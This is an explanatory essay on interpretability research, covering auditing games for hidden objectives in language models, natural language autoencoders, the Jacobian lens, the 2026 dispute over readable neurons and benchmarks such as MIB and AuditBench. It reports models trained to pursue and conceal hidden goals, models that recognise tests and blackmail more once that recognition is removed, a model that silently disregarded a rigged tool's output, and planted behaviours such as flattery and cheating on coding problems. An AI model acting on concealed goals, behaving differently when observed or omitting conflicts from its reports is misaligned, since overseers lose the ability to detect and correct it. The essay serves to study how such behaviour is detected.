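Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained it harder to keep its secret, after which such tricks almost never worked. They then tried a standard SAE not trained on the invented documents. One of its features was active both on those documents and where the model exploited a flaw, across behaviours as different as recommending films and adding needless decimal places. This suggests that an SAE can do more than search. But in the original Llama model the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know the answer.

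The game showed that people can audit a model for a hidden goal, and Anthropic later used methods from it to audit real models. The game is much weaker evidence that auditors need SAEs, because a company auditing its own model can search the training data instead. That search fails, though, when the harmful text is extremely rare or when no particular text caused the problem.

### Activations turned into sentences

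Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that works without the training data. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences, in four steps:

1. Researchers record an activation vector h from the model they want to study, at one layer and one token.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives h in the place of a word and writes a short text about it.
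3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller still.

Suppose the activation h is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one text, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it produces (1, 0) from another, the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts like the first. An SAE also has to rebuild an activation from something people can read, but it is limited to a fixed list of features.

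The two copies could lower this error by developing a private code, and in some early experiments the text did turn to garble as the error fell. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language. After training on the summaries, the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Training on the error raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

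### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. A similar pattern in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they searched for such examples and found them.

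This is perhaps the clearest practical success, because the training data independently confirmed the explanation. A simple program that flags examples whose question and answer are in different languages would presumably have found the same ones, but someone would have had to think of running it. Nobody measured how long that would have taken the researchers without the NLA.

In another case, the user asked the model to do arithmetic with a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect one another and the output. The graph, a product of the older, more ambitious research, confirmed what the newer tool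 had suggested, because it showed features for "ends with 91" active while the model was still reading the problem.

The NLA also let the researchers look for cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the NLA's text for any of them described the situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed signs of recognising the test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases on a test of destructive actions while coding. The figure for real conversations on Claude's website was under 1%.

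The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, a sample of 50 tokens would contain a false alarm about 5% of the time. The low figure for real conversations limits how common such errors can be, at least on that kind of text. The measure can also miss recognition. On a blackmail test, it detected recognition less often than reading the model's output did, partly because a sample of 50 tokens can easily skip the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one set of tests with another. It passed three checks of that kind: it was higher on tests than in real use, moved in the expected direction under steering, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

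They did not compare the NLA with a linear probe for recognising tests, or with asking the model afterwards whether it had been in one. They distrust the model's answer because it could work out that it was in a test only when asked, or could lie, but those are good reasons to run the comparison.

### The game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the auditing game, this time with a baseline. Without access to the training data, their auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools, including SAEs. If attempts are independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time at a 13% success rate, and at most 26% of the time at 3%. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's text linked this to known biases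 in reward models.

The result is impressive but has weaknesses. The researchers read activations from the layer where earlier interpretability work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual flaws but not the reward model behind them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but helps the NLA.

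A more basic problem is that the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained the secret. When it mentioned reward-model bias, the information may have come from the activation or from those weights. An auditor who only wants to learn the secret can mostly ignore the difference, but it is very important to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment.

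### Invented explanations

NLAs also produce false statements. When Opus 4.6 processed the first line of a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one NLA text quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA text named a source that the passage did not mention. Readers can easily catch such errors by comparing the text with the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

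Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from the text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims were true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while the reconstruction improved, so lower reconstruction error was a poor guide to truth here, as it had been for SAEs.

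The researchers also tested whether the texts were related to what the model did next. In the couplet, the NLA's text at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with a few related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two resulting vectors to steer the model, which then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in clumsy sentences. The explanation could have failed this test, so the result gives some support to the claim that the model was planning the rhyme.

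The parts of NLAs come mostly from ordinary machine learning: language models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box and say that it can't reveal the algorithms a model uses. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, the same year that Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results, and Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design in 2026. This suggests that NLAs would exist without SAEs. The three-year gap after the 2023 proposal probably had more to do with waiting for capable models than with waiting for a theory of features.

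The people are harder to separate from the earlier research. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the three lead authors on the NLA work, had earlier run the 113-task test of SAEs. He knew their weaknesses well, which put him in a good position to try something else. If researchers learn to invent better methods by working on ones that fail, basic research deserves some credit that comparing tools won't show.

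### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's next tool, the Jacobian lens, came out of a more theoretical project. The company's *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026) accompanied a paper on whether language models have something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain, a small store of information that many processes can use at once. The researchers developed the lens to look for such a store. It translates an activation into a list of words that the model is inclined to produce, now or later.

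The Jacobian lens refines the logit lens, an older and very simple tool. A language model turns the activations of its last layer into a score for every word or piece of a word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. This often fails because different layers can represent the same concept in different directions.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the correction. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation h at one layer would change the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These effects form a matrix, the Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix J, and then compute

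scores = W · norm(J h)

where W is the model's usual conversion from activations to word scores and norm is its usual rescaling. In a toy model with two numbers per layer, suppose that the last layer uses the first number for "cat" and the second for "dog", but an earlier layer uses them the other way round. For an early activation of (0.9, 0.1), the logit lens gives "cat". The matrix J swaps the numbers to (0.1, 0.9), so the Jacobian lens gives "dog", which is right.

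The researchers used the lens to repeat the earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario. They removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the model's activations. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 (7%). That rate is close to the earlier maximum of 8–9%, though the tests were different.

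They also tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of answers to ordinary questions, even "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a similar model without the hidden objective, and neither word appeared when the logit lens was used on the misaligned model. The comparison was fair, and the new lens did better than this simpler method. However, the researchers knew which words to count, while an auditor would have to notice them in a list dominated by words such as "assistant" and "chat".

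*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, judges the lens comparable to SAEs, clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them. It finds the result on the hidden objective impressive and the blackmail experiment less convincing. Removing the direction for "fictional" makes the model less likely to write the word, and that omission may be what changes its later behaviour. If so, the experiment would reveal little about whether the model recognises a scenario as fictional without saying so.

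The review also reports that the lens needs few resources. The reviewer and two collaborators reproduced several results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 texts, while an NLA for a model of similar size took a day and a half to train on 16 specialised chips. Anthropic's automated auditor did about as well with the lens as with an NLA in four of six cases, although the correct answers came from the NLA study. In the Russian case, the lens showed no words related to Russian before "vodka", so it did not confirm what the NLA had suggested and the training data supported.

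A reader who commented on the review ran a stricter test of whether the lens could detect when a model had silently followed a hint, and set the required margin in advance. The lens scored 0.746 and a method that only counts words scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the required margin. The test used one small model. In October 2026, after the test, Anthropic described an improved version of the lens that discards the noisiest activations and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

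The Jacobian lens, more than any other new tool, came from curiosity about how networks work. Researchers built it to answer a scientific question about shared representations, and found practical uses for it in the same project. They used SAE features to check whether the lens had found directions that matter to the rest of the network, but they could have built it without SAEs, from the logit lens and some calculus.

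### Probes in products

NLAs are too slow to monitor a system in everyday use. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Linear probes use little enough compute to run while the model works, so they suit products much better.

The best-documented practical success is the Rakuten detector, which came about two years after the SAE research of 2023 and would not exist in its present form without it. But the fine-tuned DeBERTa did at least as well, so the research can be credited mainly with making further detectors cheap to add. Goodfire, which makes that argument, sells interpretability to companies, so independent cost figures would be more convincing.

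### How much of this is a delayed payoff?

| Success | Main source of the method | Best alternative tried | Likely without SAE research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests | Steering vectors, an older tool | SAE features, which did no better; realistic tests not compared | Yes |
| Finding the hidden objective with training data | Data access, partly through SAEs | Text search, which found the documents almost at once | Yes |
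| Explaining Opus 4.6's replies in Russian | NLAs, mostly ordinary machine learning | None | Yes |
| Finding the hidden objective without training data | NLAs | Other tools, including SAEs: under 3%, against 12–15% | Probably, if auditors found the right layer |
| Signs of the hidden objective on ordinary prompts | Jacobian lens, from basic research and the logit lens | Logit lens, which found neither word | Yes |
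| Detecting personal information at Rakuten | SAE probes | Fine-tuned DeBERTa, which did at least as well | Yes, at a higher cost for each new detector |

None of these cases quite fits what defenders of basic research usually mean by a delayed payoff, in which an old discovery with no apparent use becomes essential to something useful. In several cases, SAEs helped researchers track features during training, choose a layer and confirm how the model did its arithmetic, but the researchers could probably have done most of the practical work without them. NLAs and the Jacobian lens were useful almost as soon as they existed.

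The successes count against the broader claim that looking inside networks is a waste of time. In the auditing game without training data, an agent that could only talk to the model almost always failed, while one with the NLA did clearly better. That is stronger evidence than the many cases without a good baseline, even though it comes from a single artificial model that Anthropic built and tested itself. The evidence also favours a particular way of looking inside, because NLAs and the Jacobian lens mostly show what a model represents at a given moment, not how it computes the answer. These tools may encourage researchers who want a complete account of the computation, but those researchers still have to show that such an account would let an auditor do something that a good description of the activations would not.

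## What does the 2026 dispute over readable neurons show?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped convince the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts, announced that he had changed his mind. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper on InceptionV1, and in 2023 he started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay he published on 15 October and labels a working hypothesis, argues that most neurons have one main job and that researchers can study them directly. If he is right, a full account of a network's computation may be much closer than even most ambitious researchers assumed, and SAEs are meant to separate concepts that neurons mostly don't mix.

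### The cat and car neuron

The essay returns to the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the extracts in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spent a few seconds wondering what single thing the neuron might detect. His answer was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

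This reading predicts how the neuron will respond to other pictures. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

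Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. The wiring that first suggested superposition runs from a clean car detector to neurons that mostly detect dogs, and the pose neurons could explain it. If cars and dogs can share a pose, the network was grouping similar things rather than storing car features in whichever neurons had room.

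An older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, rejects the same kind of explanation, arguing that if the neuron detected something like sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. It reports that researchers had run experiments of this kind on similar neurons and found that they responded only to cats and cars. The pool tables and bullet trains contradict that finding. InceptionV1 is public, so anyone can test whether the neuron responds to pointed objects by showing it a few hundred of them.

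To test whether the neuron responds to the shape or the object, researchers could show it a plain V, a cat with a rounded face and a car from the side. If the plain V activates the neuron as strongly as a cat does and the rounded cat doesn't activate it, Cammarata is right about this neuron. If the rounded cat still activates it, the neuron has some other way of detecting cats. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature, which is a little closer to the old reading. His explanation also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs, which Olah and colleagues found in 2020.

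### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata calls his general explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron adds new uses related to its existing ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last uses would think the network had combined them at random.

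If concepts share a neuron because of superposition, the network could have packed them in many almost equally good ways, so learning which ones share a neuron reveals almost nothing. Researchers then need a second model, such as an SAE, to separate them. If concepts share a neuron because of recursive generalization, the grouping is a clue to what the network treats as similar.

Some of his examples are more convincing than the V. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses written in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. He thought the mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". Translating the Bengali also led to "pr". He had the "pr" explanation before he decoded the addresses, so they could have proved it wrong, whereas with the cats and cars he looked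 at the images first and then thought of something that fitted them.

Cammarata's most important experiment concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where the original researchers found almost none of the neurons easy to interpret. He blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. When he keeps the model size and training data the same but adds newer techniques that help deep layers learn, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is a problem for the idea that networks mix concepts simply because they run out of neurons, since the number of neurons did not change. But "overflow" also sounds like a shortage, and the better architecture may have relieved it by spreading the work over more layers.

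### What the percentages count

The figures that attracted most attention came from language models.

| Network | What researchers counted | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's explanation captured at least half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |

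About 7% of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand 2–4% of them. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

A pole is one end of a neuron's activation range. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The network can use the two poles for different things. Neurons in GPT-2 effectively have one pole, because they cut off nearly all negative values.

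Counting poles instead of whole neurons makes a high score easier to reach. If a neuron responded to recipes at one pole and tax law at the other, each pole would count as representing a single concept, although by the older standard the neuron mixes two unrelated concepts.

The two GPT-2 figures are not comparable either. In 2023 a neuron qualified only if a short explanation predicted its activations well. Suppose the "iy" neuron has an activation of 2 on four of eight tokens, two containing "iy" and two from the phrase "do it yourself", and 0 on the other four. The explanation "the letters iy" predicts 2 for the first two tokens and 0 for the rest. Its correlation with the real activations is

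4 / √48 ≈ 0.58

The square of this correlation is one third, so the explanation accounts for a third of the variance, and the neuron fails. In the 2026 count, the same neuron passes because it has one main function and a related secondary one.

The 1.7% also partly reflected how well GPT-4 could guess, and Cammarata now works with far better AI tools. Some of the increase is therefore real progress in explaining neurons and some comes from the easier criterion, but nobody has published a breakdown. Sampling error is too small to explain the increase, since a random sample of 500 gives a figure accurate to about four percentage points. Running the 2023 scoring on the same 500 neurons with the new explanations would help separate real progress from the effect of the easier criterion.

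### "Not a significant update"

Several people at OpenAI were very excited about the essay, and one thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability specialists were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Leo Gao's view is known only second-hand, from Evžen Wybitul, who commented on the reaction online and counted him among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was "fine".

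Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were correct, because a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which makes more than a trillion pairs, and larger groups add more combinations. Researchers would need to explain how the neurons work together in circuits. The team also doesn't understand 2–4% of the poles, which is still roughly 65,000 to 130,000 of them.

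Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, as in a crossword, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He also says that larger models learn narrower neurons. Explaining the whole network might then be easier than picking out the parts related to deception, which probably consist of many smaller pieces that nobody would know to look for. If he is right, the time needed to explain a new neuron should fall as the share already explained rises, which someone could test now by plotting one against the other.

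Other critics doubted that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises replies gathered by MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against its sceptics, said the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC, the group that published the tiny AlgZoo networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata's 90% counts neurons with a recognisable job, while Hilton's figure covers the computation as a whole, so the two are compatible. A reader who sees only the 90% could easily mistake it for the share of the computation that researchers understand.

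Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper with more detail on the Kimi K3 results, but it had not been published when IBTimes UK reported on the dispute. Until it appears, other researchers can't check how the audits set their thresholds. HeadTopics notes that the Qwen percentages depend on those thresholds.

### Neurons in earlier research

Earlier work also supports Cammarata's view that neurons are more readable than people thought. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* reported in 2021 that researchers could readily interpret most neurons in a version of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These look different but share a theme, much like the offshoots in the new essay. The paper also warned that studying single neurons could not fully document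 the model's behaviour.

Two papers from earlier in 2026 used criteria that researchers can calculate. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons describe its computations as sparsely as SAE features do, so they could trace circuits through the neurons without training an SAE. Arora and Wu had also led AxBench, where SAEs lost to simple baselines. Their circuit study measured how few units an explanation needs, and a short explanation can still contain neurons that nobody can name.

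*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the neurons in its experiments are specialised for one cluster of inputs, and many of those respond mostly to that cluster. A neuron scores close to 1 if it is active almost exclusively on its cluster, and it counts as monosemantic if it scores above ½. This threshold is also lenient, but the researchers state it, so readers can choose a stricter one.

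Together these studies make it fairly likely that the field gave up on neurons too early, but they don't show that superposition is wrong. A network could give every neuron one main function and still store thousands of rare features as weak activity spread over many neurons. Anyone who looked only at the strongest responses would miss those features. Features did overlap in the toy networks of 2022, and in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, no single neuron corresponded to the Arabic script feature. Perhaps large networks need superposition much less than small ones do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published the month after the essay, still gives superposition as a cause of polysemantic neurons.

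### If he is right

Much research started from the interpretation that Cammarata now rejects. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), for example, describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier to the original study of that network, and uses SAEs to get past it. If Cammarata is right, such work would lose its main motivation but keep some of its value, since an SAE can find useful directions whether or not the neurons are readable. The benchmark losses of 2025 would also have a new explanation, which is that SAEs approximated, with errors, a network that researchers could have read without them. The losses would then count against SAEs but hardly at all against ambitious interpretability.

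Practical tasks showed that SAE features were not helping much, which gave people a reason to question the theory behind them. But a poor score at detecting harmful requests could come from bad features, missing features or a badly trained SAE, so it would not have revealed the V shape. The habit of trying simple methods first might have helped more. If researchers had routinely compared SAE features with the best single neurons, they might have made Arora and Wu's discovery years earlier.

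Curiosity led Cammarata to reexamine an image classifier from 2014 that nobody needs to monitor. A team that ranked projects by their results on current safety problems would not have chosen this one. But curiosity-driven researchers had also introduced the misreading, if it is one, and left it in place for six years, even though Cammarata had studied the model for thousands of hours.

The claim that cats and cars had nothing in common was a hypothesis that needed testing. A few dozen pictures of pointed objects might have been enough to test it, without any practical task. This fits Gao's view that basic science can supply its own tests, but it also supports Google DeepMind's complaint that researchers left to themselves tend not to run those tests.

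### If the criterion is too loose

People who look for a hidden theme can find one in almost anything. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships, insulin and a few other things. The list looks random until he reveals that Italy produces all of them. The example shows equally well how a neuron could have a single meaning that nobody notices and how a clever observer could invent a meaning for a random list. Researchers could tell the difference by testing the neuron on Italian wine and spectacles, which it has to respond to if the theme is real.

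The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how broad the categories are. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a neuron for cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if it is species. An auditor who may choose the category after seeing the examples will nearly always find one that fits. Cammarata makes this harder to prevent when he attributes much apparent polysemanticity to poor tools and poor explanations, because an auditor can then always blame those for a failure to explain a neuron.

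A null model would show how much this matters. Researchers could mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and give the mixture to the same auditors, without telling them. Let f be the share of these mixtures that they accept as having one main job, and u the true share of single-job poles. If the auditors accept every real one, the audit will report

reported share = u + (1 − u) f

A reported 90% means a true share of 89% if f is 0.1, but only 50% if f is 0.8. The test is easy to run, and the result would either rebut much of Nanda's objection or confirm it. A copy of the network with random weights would be another useful control.

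*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a stricter criterion. A neuron represents "blue" if it is strongly active on the word, stays close to zero otherwise, and moves the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when researchers change its activation. The requirement to stay close to zero rules out unexplained offshoots. The requirement about outputs should suit Cammarata, who now thinks of neurons as controlling what passes through a network and calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". If that is his view, predicting what happens when he switches a neuron off would support it better than counting neurons with one meaning.

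Gao's replacement test, applied to a large random set of neurons at once, would give the strongest evidence. If the model still predicts text almost as well with the activations that the explanations imply in place of the real ones, the explanations contain most of what the network uses, and the offshoots and weak activations can't matter much. If its predictions get much worse, the 90% figure measures something much less than understanding. The natural comparison would be the same test on SAE features with explanations of the same length.

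A practical test could also repeat Smith and colleagues' experiment on harmful requests, replacing the SAE features with 20 neurons chosen for their explanations. A good result on the unfamiliar prompts would be impressive, because SAEs failed there. A bad result would be weaker evidence against the neurons, since Cammarata expects concepts like deception, and presumably harm, to consist of many small parts.

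### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI was interested in this work before the essay appeared. In the summer of 2026, while its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. Another article in The Information, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. The acquisition price under discussion was at least four times the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued Goodfire in February.

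The talks ended without a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The size of the proposed price is evidence that OpenAI, which has incidents to explain, strongly wants to see inside its models, but it has no bearing on whether neurons are clean.

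On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI, analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish their findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

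This work could test Cammarata's claim in practice, provided that Goodfire reports which methods it used. The evidence for the claim would be much stronger if the researchers found the cause of some bad behaviour by reading neurons, after linear probes and a search of the training data had missed it. If they succeed with probes or SAEs instead, OpenAI will have a useful service, but the question about neurons will be no closer to an answer than it was in October.

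## What evidence would separate a dead end from an immature science?

Evidence can show whether interpretability is a dead end or an immature science only if it is likely in one case and unlikely in the other. Another loss to a linear probe would not qualify, because it is expected in both cases. A better test is one where someone who expects a dead end and someone who expects slow progress would predict different results beforehand.

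Some existing benchmarks come close to this. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for locating the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models for *AuditBench* and had an AI agent search for them with different tools. The table lists seven observations that could distinguish a dead end from an immature science.

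| Observation | If the approach is a dead end | If it is immature | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the best baseline over successive methods | Stays the same when both sides get equal effort | Shrinks | About 40% smaller for SAE steering; no significant change for probing |
| Tasks where simple baselines fail | Tools that read internals fail too | Some of them succeed | NLAs found one hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts, other tools in under 3% |
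| Blind searches with a known answer | Internals add nothing to questioning the model | They add something, and more each year | Small gains on the easiest AuditBench models, small losses on harder ones |
| Explanations that predict behaviour nobody has seen | Right no more often than simple rules | Right more and more often | Single successes, such as the changed rhyme; mixed scores on MIB |
| Results that carry over to new architectures | Each network needs its own explanation | Methods transfer with little change | Some transfer between transformers, the standard design for language models; little evidence beyond them |
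| Practical methods that needed earlier basic findings | None, or engineers would have found them anyway | Several, with a clear line of descent | Some for building better models; no clear case for safety |
| Scores on the strictest intrinsic tests | Stay at zero | Rise, in small networks first | Zero for every method when Gao wrote in December 2025 |

When AxBench was re-run with better-chosen features, the SAEs' gap to prompting shrank by 40%, from 0.884 to 0.529. That figure is probably too high because the re-run left out the concepts on which the SAEs did worst. To measure a trend properly, researchers need to keep the same concepts from year to year and let supporters of the baseline improve it too.

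### Locating a computation

MIB covers four tasks: completing sentences about who gave what to whom, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the multiple-choice and science questions because interpretability researchers had rarely studied them, which makes it harder to do well by tuning a method to familiar examples. Teams upload their results, and the organisers score them on private test data.

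In one half of the benchmark, a method has to find the circuit behind each behaviour. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. The score starts from

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

For m(circuit), researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a paired prompt that has a different answer. For m(nothing), they replace all the model's activations this way. If m is 4 for the whole model, 2 for the circuit and −4 for nothing, f is 6/8, or 0.75, which is 0.25 away from the whole model's value of 1. MIB averages this distance over circuits of many sizes, so a perfect score is zero.

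On the sentences about giving, random circuits in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74 and the best methods scored 0.01 (lower is better). On the harder science questions, the best score was 0.18. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a circuit they already knew. The best method distinguished that circuit's connections from the others with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores.

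These results are hard to reconcile with the most extreme dead-end view, that a network spreads each behaviour so widely that nobody can locate it. They are weaker evidence that anyone can understand the behaviour. A circuit shows where a computation happens, and the test covers only the difference between two paired prompts. If the prompts differ only in the names, the circuit can omit the parts that determine that a name should come next and still score as well.

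The other half of MIB comes closer to testing an explanation. Suppose researchers think that a model adds numbers by carrying the one. They run it on 17 + 25 and replace the activations that supposedly represent the carry with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the explanation is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The model would hardly ever give that answer without this replacement, so the experiment tests a prediction about unseen behaviour.

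| What the method uses to represent the concept | Carrying in addition | Answer to a science question |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this purpose | 54% | 88% |
| Selected entries of the activation vector | 47% | 85% |
| Selected SAE features | 38% | 74% |

These figures are averages over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, all three methods scored between 31% and 33% on carrying. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, where a neuron means a single entry of the activation vector. This loss is more informative than the one in AxBench's main comparison because all three methods used the same supervision. But it doesn't test Cammarata's claim, because he studies neurons inside the layers and MIB mostly uses the vector that passes between them.

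The best method predicted the result of changing the carry only about half the time, or 65% of the time at its best layer. Either the method failed to find where the model represents the carry, or the model adds without using one. A low score is consistent with both explanations, so a trial of this kind needs some networks whose algorithm researchers already know.

MIB became a public contest later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for locating concepts. The circuit entries mostly matched or slightly beat the existing scores, where lower is better. For example, the score for GPT-2 on the sentences about giving improved from 0.03 to 0.02. One entry did much worse than existing methods on colour questions in Llama, scoring 0.45 compared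 with 0.09. No team submitted a circuit for the harder science questions, where there was most room to improve.

The team that worked on concepts made significant gains, partly by using non-linear maps from activations to concepts. A more flexible map can also find a match that isn't really there, so testing the maps on random networks would be a useful control. The contest has had too few entrants so far to show a trend.

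SAEBench is less useful for this question because its results mostly compare one SAE with another. Karvonen and colleagues use it to score SAEs on reconstruction, automatic explanations, concept detection, absorption, unlearning, removal of misleading correlations, selective deletion of concepts, and separation of facts about the same thing. These scores could show that designs are improving, though the faults that Chanin found make them less reliable. Even if every design improved, they could all still lose to a linear probe.

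### Searching for what someone hid

AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected answers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

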